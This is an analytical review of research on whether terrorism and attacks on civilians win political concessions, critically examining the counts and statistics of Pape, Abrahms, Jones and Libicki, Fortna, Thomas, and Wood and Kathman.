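One of the three successes Pape credits to Hamas is hard to defend. In September 1997, Jordan captured Israeli agents who had failed to assassinate a Hamas leader there, and Israel released Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, Hamas's spiritual leader, to get them back. Pape says the release was not a concession to Hamas's territorial demands, and that he has no evidence that even Hamas attributed it to anything but American and Jordanian pressure. He still counts it among the six successes. The other two he credits to Hamas are the Israeli withdrawals of 1994 and 1995.

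### Hamas and the Oslo deadlines

Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) signed the Oslo Accords on September 13, 1993. Israel was to start withdrawing its forces from the Gaza Strip and the West Bank town of Jericho on December 13 and finish by April 13, 1994, but it missed both dates. As of April 5, the negotiators still disagreed about the size of the Palestinian police force, for which Israel had proposed 1,800 officers and the Palestinians 9,000. They also still disagreed about who would have jurisdiction in certain criminal cases, and especially about whether Israeli forces could pursue attackers into areas under Palestinian rule.

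In March, after an Israeli settler had killed 29 Palestinians in Hebron, Hamas announced five attacks in retaliation. Its suicide bombers killed 15 Israeli civilians in the first two, on April 6 and April 13. On April 18, the Knesset, Israel's parliament, voted to withdraw and in effect accepted the Palestinian position on both questions. Hamas then called off the remaining three attacks. The withdrawal began on May 4 and took a few weeks.

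On the day of the second bombing, Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin said that the only response to Hamas and other enemies of peace was "to accelerate the negotiations". In the Knesset on April 18, he said that ruling over the Palestinians "exacts a painful price" and that every bus and every home in Israel was a target. Efraim Inbar, an Israeli scholar whom Pape quotes, concluded that Islamist terrorism had at first contributed to Rabin's wish for faster negotiations.

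An obvious rival explanation is that Israel left because it had already promised to. Pape answers that it had missed its deadlines and, in early April, did not seem ready to leave if that required concessions on the police and jurisdiction. This is a good reason to think the bombings could have made a difference, but it doesn't establish that they did. The final deadline fell on April 13, the day of the second bombing. One would expect a vote five days later if the bombings had worked, but also if the negotiators had been holding out until the last moment, as negotiators often do.

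Rabin's words aren't conclusive evidence either. He was speeding up a deal with the PLO, Hamas's rival, to keep opponents of the deal from destroying it. He was also defending a disputed withdrawal to the public, which gave him a reason to stress how dangerous it would be to stay. Pape acknowledges that Hamas may not have meant the attacks as coercion and that its leaders apparently did not expect the result. If Hamas was trying to wreck the negotiations, as Kydd and Walter suppose, then the attacks failed, because Israel decided to move faster.

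The evidence from 1995 is better. Hamas and Islamic Jihad, a smaller Palestinian group, suspended their attacks after Israel agreed in March to begin leaving West Bank towns by July 1. Israel then announced that it could not begin before April 1996 because it had not finished roads that would let settlers bypass the towns. The two groups killed 11 civilians in new attacks on July 24 and August 21. In September, Israel agreed to leave in December, four months earlier than it had said was possible, even though the roads still weren't ready, and the attacks stopped. When an interviewer asked Rabin why he would leave places from which attackers might come, he asked whether the alternative was "to have double the amount of terror".

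Israeli spokesmen often said that the bombings were delaying the withdrawal. Pape quotes an editorial from the Israeli newspaper *Yediot Aharonot* that fits both interpretations. It said that if the bombers wanted Israel to abandon Oslo, they had apparently failed, because Rabin was inclined to speed up the talks. At most, the two episodes are evidence that the bombings changed the timing and terms of withdrawals that Israel had already accepted in principle. Under Pape's rules, this is enough to count them as two of the six successes.

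### Recounting the same campaigns

The success rate changes a great deal when one applies different standards to Pape's own table.

| What counts as success | Successes | Campaigns | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government moved towards the group's goals, as Pape judged it | 6 | 11 | 55 percent |
| The same, but without the release of Yassin | 5 | 11 | 45 percent |
| Only changes that Pape considers clearly due to coercion | 3 | 11 | 27 percent |
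| Only full achievement of the territorial aim | 1 | 11 | 9 percent |

Pape says he applied the same standards to coercion between states, which by his account works less than a third of the time, so comparing the 27 percent directly with that figure would be unfair. Still, his claim that suicide campaigns did unusually well depends on the three Hamas cases that he calls less clear-cut. The figure for states is also uncertain. The University of Chicago Magazine, reporting on the study before its publication, put the success rate of air raids and economic sanctions at 10 to 20 percent.

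Abrahms objects that ten of the eleven campaigns targeted only three countries (Israel, Sri Lanka and Turkey), and that six targeted Israel. This makes the success rate less reliable but does not show that it is too high. Even if the eleven campaigns were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for 6 successes out of 11 would run from about 23 to 83 percent. Because only four groups carried out the campaigns, and a government's response to one campaign affects the next, the uncertainty is greater still. Counting each group once, by its best result, would raise the rate to three out of four, but four groups are too few to support conclusions about terrorism in general.

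Abrahms also objects to what Pape counts as a gain. He accuses Pape of ignoring the growth in the number of Israeli settlers in the occupied territories, which he puts at 167 percent over the period. Pape does say in the article that settlement "almost doubled" and that the concessions were more modest than they might appear, but he still counts the withdrawals as successes. Whether they were depends on what Hamas wanted. It made progress if the aim was to get Israeli soldiers out of particular towns, but if the aim was to end Israeli control of the territories, settlement growth suggests that the situation was getting worse.

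In an article for openDemocracy, Abrahms names Hezbollah and the Tamil Tigers as groups that achieved their goals while mainly attacking military targets. Excluding such guerrilla groups removes three successes from Pape's table. Hamas's three remain unless one also accepts that Hamas gained nothing important, so Abrahms needs both objections to conclude that killing civilians never worked.

Abrahms (2012) adds that Pape mixes outcome goals with organisational ones, such as the return of a prisoner. Yassin's release is the natural example, although Pape lists that campaign's aim as an Israeli withdrawal. Pape lists a prisoner's release as the aim of only one campaign, the PKK's in 1999. That campaign failed, so leaving out such campaigns would raise the success rate slightly.

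The lowest published recount is by the political scientist Assaf Moghadam, who put the success rate at 24 percent in *Suicide Terrorism, Occupation, and the Globalization of Martyrdom* (2006). He was responding to *Dying to Win* (2005), the book that followed Pape's article. *Dying to Win* covers the years to 2003 and counts seven successes in thirteen completed campaigns, or 54 percent. It adds one success to the article's count, a second round of talks between Sri Lanka and the Tamil Tigers, and one failure, a campaign by Sikh militants in India.

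Moghadam reached his figure of 24 percent after reanalysing three of the campaigns. No whole number of successes out of thirteen gives that percentage, so he must also have changed the number of campaigns. Abrahms cites him for the objection that Pape leaves out ongoing campaigns, even those that have made no political progress for decades. The National Interest (2005) lists 17 campaigns in the book, not counting one that had just begun in Iraq. Moghadam would get 24 percent if he rejected three of the seven successes and divided the other four by all 17 campaigns, though this calculation is inferred from the totals.

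On that reconstruction, rejecting three of the seven successes would lower the success rate more than adding the ongoing campaigns would. Rejecting the three but still counting only the thirteen completed campaigns would lower the rate from 54 to 31 percent. Adding the ongoing campaigns but keeping all seven successes would lower it to 41 percent.

The case for counting ongoing campaigns as failures is fairly weak here. Of the five that Pape listed as ongoing at the end of 2001, four had begun in 2000 or 2001 and the other in 1996, so none had been failing for decades. Excluding them could still have inflated the success rate if failing campaigns tended to last longer than successful ones. But among the completed campaigns, the successes lasted longer, with a median of about nine months compared with five for the failures.

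### Errors in the list of attacks

All these recounts assume that Pape recorded the attacks correctly. In *Suicide Terrorism* (2005), Martin Kramer, a historian of the Middle East, checked some of the Lebanese cases against his own knowledge of the period. He points out that Pape attributes two attacks to Hezbollah that others carried out, one in June 1984 by its rival Amal and one in April 1985 by a member of a secular pro-Syrian party. Pape also lists 23 deaths in a June 1985 attack on an Israeli post in Beirut, but the Israelis had long since left the city. Pape seems to have confused it with an attack on the Lebanese army the day before. For a September 1985 attack, Pape reports 37 deaths, but according to Kramer only the attacker died.

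The first three of these errors concern a single campaign, which Pape lists as six Hezbollah attacks on Israel between 1983 and 1985. Kramer's corrections leave only three attacks that Hezbollah could have carried out. Israel still withdrew from most of Lebanon, but the corrections make it harder to say whose success this was, since Pape defines a campaign as the work of one group or of several cooperating groups. Kramer reports that secular pro-Syrian groups carried out three attacks for every one by Hezbollah in these years, and some of those groups were competing with Hezbollah.

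Kramer accepts that groups choose suicide attacks for strategic reasons, and that Rabin's words and actions gave Hamas every reason to think its bombings were working. But he denies that the bombings helped the Palestinian national cause. In his view, they led Israel to reoccupy much of the West Bank and made its security fence seem legitimate, while Hamas's real gain was an end to the PLO's political monopoly. However, Israel reoccupied those areas during the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, so the reoccupation is evidence about later bombings rather than those of 1994 and 1995.

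### Pape's defence

Pape's article already contains much of his defence of the count. To explain why groups keep choosing suicide attacks, he needs to show only that their leaders could reasonably believe the attacks had worked. He expected these leaders to interpret doubtful cases in their own favour, so he checked whether other people agreed with them, including Israeli leaders, neutral analysts and Arab journalists. Many did agree about the events of 1994 and 1995. This is a sensible way to decide whether the belief was reasonable, but it can't show that the belief was true, because all these people were watching the same events and none of them knew what Israel would have done without the bombings.

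Pape's formal reply to critics, *Methods and Findings in the Study of Suicide Terrorism* (2008), deals with a different complaint. Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues (2008) had argued in *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* that he could not identify the causes of suicide terrorism by studying only cases in which it occurred. Pape called the charge "simply wrong", and in Good Authority's *Reassessing the Reassessment of the Logic of Suicide Terrorism* he pointed out that his book also examines cases without suicide attacks.

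Those cases matter for the success rate too. The book covers fourteen nationalist rebellions since 1980 against democracies whose main religion differed from the rebels' own. The rebels used suicide attacks in seven of them and, Pape says, won concessions without such attacks in the other seven. We can't tell from this comparison whether suicide attacks work less well than the alternatives or whether groups turn to them only after ordinary rebellion has failed. If groups do use them as a last resort, they are facing the most stubborn governments, and even a modest success rate might be an achievement.

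### What happened afterwards

Some of the results look different today. In 2005, Pape wrote that Sri Lanka was still negotiating with the Tamil Tigers. The talks collapsed, and in May 2009 the Sri Lankan army destroyed the Tigers as a fighting force. Both of the successes Pape counted for the group were talks, and neither brought it a state.

The PKK's two failed campaigns have still not achieved their aims. In May 2025, the group announced that it would disband and end its armed struggle, after its leader, Abdullah Öcalan, called on it to do so. Turkey had not granted the Kurds autonomy, and Öcalan was still in prison 26 years after the campaign for his release.

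Hezbollah's suicide campaign of 1985 and 1986 is now less clearly a failure. Israel left its strip of southern Lebanon in 2000, and Abrahms counts this as a success for Hezbollah. But the suicide campaign there had ended fourteen years earlier, so the guerrilla war that followed is a more likely cause of the withdrawal.

The five campaigns that were unfinished in 2001 have also had time to produce results. Russia still controls Chechnya, and India still controls its part of Kashmir. The Tamil Tigers obtained talks, but these later collapsed. In May 2003, the United States decided to withdraw most of its troops from Saudi Arabia, which had been one of al-Qaeda's main demands. Pape calls this a partial concession but doubts that it satisfied al-Qaeda, because the conquest of Iraq had increased American power in the region. Israel sent its army back into West Bank towns during the second intifada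 but removed its soldiers and settlers from Gaza in 2005. Counting every partial concession and every round of talks as a success could now give nine successes in sixteen campaigns, or 56 percent. The rate is still only 6 percent if a group must achieve its whole aim, because the departure from Lebanon in 1984 is then the only success.

In *The Globalization of Martyrdom*, Moghadam later examined 1,270 suicide attacks from 1981 to 2007, nearly seven times as many as Pape had. He focuses on why the attacks spread, which he attributes to the rise of al-Qaeda and its ideology, rather than on what they achieved. The results of the later attacks would be harder to determine than those of Pape's campaigns. Kramer mentions dozens of suicide bombings by Sunnis against Shiites in Iraq and Pakistan, where it is often unclear what concession the attackers wanted, or from whom.

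## Comparing attacks on civilians with attacks on soldiers

All the campaigns Pape counted used suicide attacks, so his count can't show whether a group gains more by killing civilians or by killing soldiers. In 2006, Abrahms tried to find out by dividing the 28 groups on the State Department's list into those that mainly attacked civilians and those that mainly attacked military and diplomatic targets.

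### Forty-two aims and three successes

Abrahms took the groups' aims from standard reference works and scored the outcomes generously. He credited every success to the group's violence, even where a peace process might explain it. He also counted successes from before 2001 and did not penalise groups whose attacks had provoked a harsh response.

Even so, only 3 of the 42 aims, or 7 percent, succeeded. Hezbollah achieved two of them when the foreign peacekeepers left Lebanon in 1984 and the Israeli army left in 2000. The third was the Tamil Tigers' aim of winning territory, which they partly achieved. Four more aims were "limited successes", and including them raises the rate to 17 percent. These were al-Qaeda's aim of expelling the United States from the Persian Gulf, the separate aims of Hamas and Islamic Jihad to found a state in historic Palestine, and the Colombian guerrilla group FARC's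 aim of establishing peasant rule.

All three successes went to groups that mainly attacked military targets, and all three concerned territory. Abrahms calls an aim limited if the group wants to evict a foreign army or win land for national self-determination. He calls it maximalist if the group wants to transform a country's political system or to destroy the country because of its values. Some aims, such as ending relations between the United States and Greece, are neither. Sorting his 42 aims by both type and target gives these success rates:

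| Type of aim | Groups mainly attacking military targets | Groups mainly attacking civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Limited (territory) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| Maximalist | 0 of 7 | 0 of 18 |
| Other | 0 of 2 | 0 of 7 |

Abrahms reports that maximalist aims failed in all 22 cases. His table lists 25, but he left out three limited successes, which he counted as neither successes nor failures. For territorial aims, he included al-Qaeda's limited success in the total of eight cases when he calculated a success rate of 3 in 8.

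### How much three successes can show

If a group's choice of target made no difference, the three successes would fall at random among the 42 aims. The chance that all three would land among the 14 aims of the groups that mainly attacked military targets is

(14/42) × (13/41) × (12/40) = 3.2 percent.

This seems to meet the usual threshold for statistical significance, which is that a result would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. But the calculation counts Hezbollah's two successes as if they came from unrelated groups, and it doesn't account for the type of aim. Adjusting for either makes the split much less surprising.

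| What is compared | Chance that every success falls on the military side |
|---|---|
| All 42 aims | 3 percent |
| All 28 groups, of which 2 succeeded | 10 percent |
| The 8 territorial aims | 18 percent |
| The 7 groups with territorial aims | 29 percent |

The Tamil Tigers have since lost the land that counted as their partial success. If we scored the groups today, Hezbollah might be the only one with a success. Nine of the 28 groups mainly attacked military targets, so if only one group succeeded, there would be a 32 percent chance that it was one of those nine even if the choice of target made no difference.

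The small number of cases also leaves a lot of uncertainty. None of the 19 groups that mainly attacked civilians succeeded, but if the true success rate for such groups were 15 percent, a sample of 19 would still contain no successes about one time in twenty. Only three of the 19 had territorial aims, and even if groups like these succeeded half the time, all three would fail one time in eight.

In *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2015), Abrahms wrote that he had found groups "far more likely to attain their demands" when they attacked military targets. This is true of the groups in his sample, but only two of them succeeded, which is too few to show whether attacking civilians ruins a group's chances, lowers them slightly or has no effect.

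The evidence for the low overall success rate is stronger. These groups had been active since 1978 on average, and only four began after 1990, so most had plenty of time to succeed.

### Territorial and maximalist aims

Abrahms argues that a group's choice of target predicts success better than its type of aim, because most territorial aims also fail and some aims are hard to classify. However, territorial aims succeeded 38 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the aims of groups that mainly attacked military targets. If the three successes were distributed at random, the chance of all three falling among the eight territorial aims would be 0.5 percent, compared with 3.2 percent for all three falling among the aims of groups that mainly attacked military targets.

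The groups that attacked civilians also made larger demands. Only 11 percent of their aims were territorial, compared with 36 percent for the groups that attacked military targets. Their demands, rather than their choice of targets, probably explain at least some of their poor record.

Disputes between states follow a similar pattern. Abrahms cites a study by Jacob Bercovitch and colleagues in which 1 in 10 Cold War disputes ended in compromise, while the coercing side won concessions in 13 of 31 disputes that were not ideological. We would also expect this from the formula pV > C, since V is very high when a government is told to give up power.

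Three of the eight territorial aims were demands that a foreign army leave. Hezbollah achieved two of these, and al-Qaeda had limited success with the third. The other five were demands for land that a state regarded as its own, and only the Tamil Tigers made any progress by Abrahms's scoring. A foreign power can lose much less by withdrawing than a state loses by giving up a province.

This difference could affect the choice of target as well as the outcome. A foreign army nearby gives a group soldiers to attack, and the foreign government may not care much about staying. Attacks on soldiers would then be correlated with success even if attacks on civilians would have worked equally well. Abrahms has too little data to separate these explanations.

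Some results also depend on debatable choices about how to classify aims. Abrahms treats a Palestinian state in all of historic Palestine as a maximalist aim, which is reasonable because such a state would replace Israel, but it is also a demand for territory. If we count the two aims of this kind as territorial, groups that mainly attacked military targets and groups that mainly attacked civilians have five territorial aims each. The former still have three successes and the latter none. But if limited successes count, both made progress on three of their five aims. Under this classification, attacking soldiers was associated with larger gains, but not with a better chance of gaining something.

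Abrahms's scoring of failures is also open to question. He says ETA made "some progress gaining civil and political rights", but he scores its campaign for a Basque state as no success, a grade he reserves for groups that made no perceptible progress. ETA did not obtain sovereignty, but if it demanded independence as an opening bid, it might have regarded greater rights as a real gain. He also gives al-Qaeda no credit for the withdrawal of Spanish troops from Iraq after the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, although one of its listed aims was to spare Muslims from "Crusader wars".

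### Groups that attack both soldiers and civilians

Most of this evidence depends on classifying each group by whether it mainly attacks civilians or soldiers. In *Roundtable on Audrey Kurth Cronin. How Terrorism Ends* (Alterman, Abrahms and colleagues, 2011), the historian Richard English asks whether and how researchers should separate groups that attack only civilians from those that attack both civilians and officials. Abrahms classifies groups by the number of attacks, regardless of how many people each attack kills. Under his rule, a group that carried out 60 ambushes that killed 2 soldiers each and 40 bombings that killed 10 civilians each would count as a guerrilla group, even though 77 percent of the people it killed were civilians.

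Diplomats count as military targets, so an embassy bombing makes a group look more like a guerrilla group, even if most of the dead are clerks and visitors.

A more serious problem is that Abrahms took the attack counts from a database, run by the American research institute RAND, that recorded only international attacks until 1998. It would normally omit a 1990 attack by the Tamil Tigers on Sri Lankan soldiers, or a massacre of Sri Lankan villagers. For groups that fought mostly at home before 1998, the classification may therefore depend on a small and unusual part of their violence.

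With so few successes, misclassifying a single group could change the conclusion. If the Tamil Tigers were counted among the groups that mainly attacked civilians, those groups would have achieved one of their 29 aims and the others two of their 13. A split at least that favourable to attacks on military targets would happen by chance 22 percent of the time. Abrahms's result therefore depends heavily on how he classified the Tamil Tigers, though he may have classified them correctly.

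### Comparing campaigns by target

Abrahms's 2012 study is a better test, comparing 125 campaigns by 54 groups. Abrahms counts a campaign when a group carries out several attacks that kill at least one person from the target country, with the stated aim of winning a political concession. A group can therefore appear on both sides of the comparison if it fights one government's army and bombs another country's civilians.

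He uses logistic regression, a method for estimating how several conditions affect the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. In a simplified form, if p is the chance that a campaign succeeds, the model is

ln(p/(1−p)) = a + b × civilian target + c × group strength + d × target strength + e × scale of aims.

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. "Civilian target" is 1 for a campaign against civilians and 0 for one against military targets. If its coefficient, b, is negative, a campaign against civilians has lower odds of success than one against military targets by an equally strong group, against an equally strong government, with aims of the same scale.

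Abrahms found that campaigns against civilians were significantly less effective than campaigns against soldiers. According to *The effectiveness of terrorism*, the difference remained after he accounted for the fighting capacity of both sides and the scale of the group's aims. This partly answers the objection that strong groups attack soldiers while weak ones attack civilians, and it is much stronger evidence than a comparison based on three successes.

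Statistical significance doesn't measure how much attacking civilians reduces a group's chance of success. If it halved the odds, for example, a group with a 40 percent chance would fall to 25 percent, while one with a 4 percent chance would fall to about 2 percent. The reduction matters much more to a group that would otherwise have a good chance of success.

A measure of fighting capacity can't capture everything that determines whom a group attacks. A group with thousands of members may have no enemy soldiers within reach, while a much smaller one may live beside a foreign garrison. If governments withdraw distant garrisons more readily than they make other concessions, attacks on soldiers will look more effective than they are. Controlling for the scale of a group's aims removes only some of this bias, because evicting a garrison and winning independence both count as territorial aims.

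Failure might also cause attacks on civilians. A group might fight an army for five years, lose most of its experienced fighters, and then turn to bombing buses because it can no longer attack barracks. If it carries out enough bombings before it collapses, researchers will record a failed campaign against civilians, even though the group was already losing when the bombings began. To check for this, they would need to know the order of events within each campaign and how the group was doing when it changed targets.

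The 125 campaigns aren't independent tests either, since the groups averaged more than two each. A fairer comparison would look at the same group fighting the same government, first with one kind of target and then with the other. Few groups provide such a comparison, and those that switch targets usually do so for a reason.

### How terrorist groups end

Larger datasets give a better idea of how rarely groups win, although they don't compare attacks on civilians with attacks on soldiers. Jones and Libicki (2008), in *How Terrorist Groups End*, found that most groups had ended by joining the political process or because police and intelligence agencies had arrested or killed key members. Their RAND study covers 648 groups that existed between 1968 and 2006. Of these, 244 were still active, and 136 had splintered, with their members continuing to use terrorism elsewhere. The other 268 ended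 as follows:

| Main reason the group ended | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the political process or turned to nonviolence | 114 | 43 percent |
| Policing | 107 | 40 percent |
| Victory | 27 | 10 percent |
| Military force | 20 | 7 percent |

The 27 groups that won make up 10 percent of the groups whose members stopped using terrorism, but only 4 percent of all 648 groups. Other counts of all groups give similar results. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of strategy, examined 457 organisations active since 1968 for her 2009 book on how terrorism ends. She found that about 5 percent achieved their goals and that the average group lasted about eight years, according to *How Terrorism Ends*, a review of the book in The National. Khusrav Gaibulloev and Todd Sandler, whose 2014 study is cited in *The effectiveness of terrorism*, counted 25 victories among 586 groups, or about 4 percent.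 But they took their information on how groups ended from Jones and Libicki, so their count isn't independent confirmation.

These datasets help with one weakness of Abrahms's 2006 list, which leaves out groups that won and disbanded before 2001, although he calls it "the universe of cases" in the summary of *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*. Jones and Libicki include such groups, but they don't count victories by groups that kept fighting, such as Hezbollah. If the 244 active groups in their data had succeeded as often as Abrahms's groups did, they would add about 17 successes, bringing the rate to about 7 percent of all 648 groups. This rough estimate suggests that leaving out those earlier winners doesn't explain why Abrahms's rate was so low.

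The 114 groups that turned to politics are harder to interpret. They include the IRA, which stopped its attacks after negotiations, the FMLN, the Salvadoran rebels who became a legal party after the peace accords of 1992, and a group that bombed a Chrysler dealership in Germany in 1995 to protest the imprisonment of an American journalist. Some of these groups won important reforms, while others probably gave up. If all of them had gained something, 53 percent of the 268 groups would count as at least partly successful. The true figure must lie between 10 and 53 percent, unless some of the groups that police or soldiers defeated had also won something first.

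A victory may also have little to do with the group's violence. According to RAND, several groups that wanted an independent Armenia disbanded after the Soviet Union collapsed, although they had played no part in its collapse. Jones and Libicki think terrorism had little or nothing to do with most of the victories they count. They consider the African National Congress (ANC) one of the most significant exceptions. The ANC turned to violence in the 1960s, and its leader, Nelson Mandela, became president of South Africa after apartheid ended.

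The ANC also achieved its aim of transforming the country's political system, which Abrahms would probably call maximalist. Jones and Libicki classify aims differently. They separate changing a government from creating an empire or remaking society, and found that no group with either of these broader aims had won since 1968. Gaibulloev and Sandler found less difference between territorial and broader aims than Abrahms did. In any given year, groups with either kind of aim were about one percentage point less likely to win or join the political process than groups that wanted to preserve the status quo.

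RAND reports that large groups won more than 25 percent of the time, while groups with fewer than 1,000 members rarely won. Nearly two-thirds of the groups had fewer than 100 members, so the low average success rate mostly describes very small organisations and may be a poor guide to the prospects of a large one. However, size could be partly a result of success, because people may join a group once it seems likely to win.

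Abrahms's explanation is that attacks on civilians convince governments that the group wants to destroy their society. Jones and Libicki argue that the importance of a group's aims counts against this explanation. But narrow aims could improve a group's chances while attacks on civilians reduced them. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare groups with similar aims but different targets.

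In the roundtable by Alterman and colleagues, Abrahms makes the related criticism that Cronin's count doesn't compare terrorism with other methods or allow for the extreme demands that many terrorist groups make. He says his 2006 study did both, but for extreme demands it offers only the comparison among eight territorial aims. He finds more support in Cronin's case studies, where she concludes that the few successful groups won "despite the use of violence against innocent civilians" rather than because of it.

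None of these datasets includes groups that never used terrorism. Studies of civil wars do include such groups, and they don't all support Abrahms. In African civil wars, Thomas found that governments offered rebels more concessions when the rebels carried out more terrorist attacks.

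## Rebels who attack civilians in civil wars

Only some rebel groups in civil wars bomb civilians, so researchers can compare them with the others to study what a group gains by attacking civilians as well as soldiers.

The groups are also more alike than those on lists of terrorist organisations. Many of these studies use the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's list of wars, which includes a conflict only if fighting between the two sides kills at least 25 people in a year. This leaves out most very small organisations. Rebels at war also have soldiers within reach, so they are less likely to attack civilians for lack of military targets. But the groups still differ in strength, aims and discipline, which could affect both whom they attack and what they win.

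### How the wars end

In *Do Terrorists Win?*, Fortna compared 104 rebel groups in wars active between 1989 and 2004, and followed the outcomes to 2009. She used data collected by the political scientist Jessica Stanton to class 24 of the groups as using high-casualty terrorism. According to Fortna's *Replication Data Notes for “Do Terrorists Win?”*, Stanton looked for bombings of specific civilian targets, such as buses, restaurants and markets. Shelling a town with artillery or bombing a military base doesn't count.

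None of the 24 groups won outright. Their wars also tended to last longer, with ongoing wars ending at 0.41 times the rate of wars without terrorism (the hazard ratio). If wars without terrorism ended at a steady rate of 0.2 a year, half of them would be over after about three and a half years. At 0.41 times that rate, it would take about eight and a half years. A long war may suit a group that mainly wants to survive, but it isn't a political gain.

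Fortna also estimated how likely each outcome was:

| Outcome | Rebels without high-casualty terrorism | Rebels with it |
|---|---|---|
| Peace agreement | 6.6 percent | 1 percent |
| Rebel victory | 3.4 percent | 0 percent |

These percentages are low because each covers only a stretch of a war. Fortna divided the wars into 566 such stretches, each with its own start and end date. If the chances stay constant and nothing else ends the war first, a 6.6 percent chance per stretch adds up to about 29 percent over five stretches, and a 1 percent chance adds up to about 5 percent. Wars with terrorism last longer, so they contain more stretches in which an agreement could come. Over twelve stretches, a 1 percent chance adds up to about 11 percent. The gap between the two kinds of group is therefore narrower over a whole war than the table suggests.

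The difference in victories is statistically weak because rebels seldom win outright, whether or not they use terrorism. None of the 24 groups that used it won, but that result is still compatible with a true victory rate as high as 12 percent. Their lower chance of reaching an agreement is better evidence that terrorism is associated with failure.

Fortna's data also help with a problem in Abrahms's comparison, in which the groups that attacked civilians tended to make larger demands. She records whether each group wanted independence, wanted to transform society or had more moderate aims, such as autonomy. She also rates each group's strength relative to the government on a five-step scale, from much weaker to much stronger. Researchers can therefore compare groups with similar aims and strength, although the scale measures strength only roughly.

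### Which groups count, and when

Seven groups in Fortna's data bombed civilian targets but don't count as using high-casualty terrorism because they attacked only infrastructure, such as power stations, pipelines and bridges, where deaths are rare. They are the ANC in South Africa, the FMLN in El Salvador, the URNG in Guatemala, the FIS in Algeria, the OLF in Ethiopia, the ELN in Colombia and the Naxalites in India. The ANC, the FMLN and the URNG reached settlements.

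Leaving these seven groups out of the terrorist category is reasonable, because cutting off a city's electricity differs from killing people on a bus, but it strongly affects the comparison. Including them would raise the number of terrorist groups from 24 to 31 and credit their three settlements to terrorist groups instead of to the other rebels. Jones and Libicki count the ANC among the few groups whose terrorism contributed to victory, whereas Fortna's main comparison puts it among the groups that did not use high-casualty terrorism. Her result therefore applies to bombings that kill many civilians, and doesn't show that every attack on a civilian target harms a group's prospects.

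Another difficulty is that Stanton recorded whether a group bombed civilians at any point in its war, and a long war gives a group more time to start. If every group had a 5 percent chance each year of turning to such bombings, whatever its prospects, about 10 percent would have done so after two years and 54 percent after fifteen. The groups classed as terrorist would then tend to have fought longer wars, even if the bombings had no effect on how long the wars lasted. Fortna counts only groups that used terrorism systematically, which excludes those that tried it once, but this doesn't remove the problem. It would be safer to class a group as terrorist only from the date of its first such bombing.

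Fortna classifies outcomes in a way that is fairly generous to the rebels. In the Uppsala data, the fighting between Britain and the IRA fades out in 1993, but she counts it as ending in an agreement because the Good Friday Agreement followed within five years. She does the same for the Moro National Liberation Front in the Philippines, which signed an agreement in 1996.

Several wars have ended since 2009. The Philippines signed an agreement with another Moro group, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), in 2014, and Colombia signed one with FARC in 2016. The Taliban, who had bombed civilians as well as soldiers, took Kabul in 2021. Counting them as a terrorist group would end such groups' record of no victories. But they won after a long guerrilla war and the withdrawal of American troops, so their victory is weak evidence that killing civilians helped them.

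### Talks and concessions from month to month

Thomas looked for smaller gains among 106 rebel groups in Africa from 1989 to 2010. For each month in which a group was fighting, she recorded whether it held formal talks with the government and what concessions it received. Her data on talks exclude secret talks and messages through intermediaries. She graded each concession from minimal to maximal, and her main analysis includes only substantial and maximal ones. Rebels received at least one of these in 142 months.

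She then compared these outcomes with the number of terrorist attacks the group carried out in the previous month. The table gives her estimates for an otherwise average group, with some figures calculated from her coefficients.

| Attacks in the previous month | Chance of talks | Concessions, relative to no attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 percent | 1 |
| 1 | 33 percent | 1.07 times as many |
| 5 | 47 percent | 1.38 times as many |
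| 10 | 65 percent | 1.89 times as many |
| 20 | 88 percent | 3.6 times as many |

The effects in the lower rows are large, but few groups ever carried out that many attacks. The average was 0.36 attacks a month, and 61 of the 106 groups used no terrorism. A group that carried out the average number of attacks in the previous month would receive only about 2 percent more concessions than one that carried out none. The 30 percent baseline for talks also looks high, since Thomas found 403 cases of talks, at most 18 percent of the 2,220 months in her analysis. The relative differences are therefore probably a better guide than the percentages themselves.

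Some of these concessions met requests for food, medicine or a different venue for talks, which had little to do with the groups' political aims. When Thomas counted only political concessions, ten attacks were associated with about 1.56 times as many, compared with 1.89 times for all concessions. The association was still statistically significant, which counts against Abrahms's view that terrorism brings groups only what they need to survive.

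Thomas argues that attacks on civilians weaken a government by showing that it can't protect them. Civilians then look to the rebels for safety, and the government loses both support and control of territory. If it responds with indiscriminate violence, it loses more support. Her example is Boko Haram, a Nigerian Islamist group that killed 44 people at a mosque in August 2013, apparently because moderate Muslims who worshipped there supported the government. That April, Nigerian soldiers had killed about 200 civilians while pursuing the group in the town of Baga. The government made several offers to negotiate.

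Counting attacks in the previous month is meant to ensure that the attacks came before the talks. But talks can last for months, and groups may attack during them to improve their terms. An attack in March would then appear to produce talks in April, even though the talks had begun in February. A better test would include only months in which no talks were already under way.

The groups that attacked most often may also have differed from the rest in ways that made governments more willing to talk. Thomas controls for strength, outside support and several other conditions, but she doesn't give each group its own baseline, so her estimates partly compare different groups rather than the same group in violent and quiet months. News coverage could also distort the results, because her data on both attacks and talks come largely from the press. A war that attracts many journalists will seem to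 have more of each.

### When more killing stops helping

Thomas's estimates are based on the assumption that each additional attack helps a group by the same proportion as the one before. In *Too Much of a Bad Thing?*, Wood and Kathman (2013) allowed for the possibility that violence helps only up to a point. They also used monthly data on African wars, but they counted the civilians that rebels intentionally killed and examined how each war ended. They used a competing-risks analysis to estimate the chance of a negotiated settlement while accounting for the other ways a war can end, such as a victory for either side.

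Good Authority's *Debating the benefits of rebel brutality* reports that a settlement became more likely as rebels killed more civilians, up to about 400 deaths a month, and less likely beyond that. Reed Wood suggests a much higher threshold in *Doing Well by Doing Bad*, where he writes that killing may become counterproductive when it approaches thousands of civilians a month. Most groups kill far fewer people than either figure. The Tamil Tigers' suicide attacks from 1995 to 2000 killed 629 people in total, by Pape's count.

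The estimates at such high levels rest on few cases, so the exact turning point probably matters less than the overall pattern, which is that more killing was associated with a better chance of a settlement for most groups in these wars. Since rebels are usually the weaker side, Good Authority treats a settlement as a sign that they won significant concessions.

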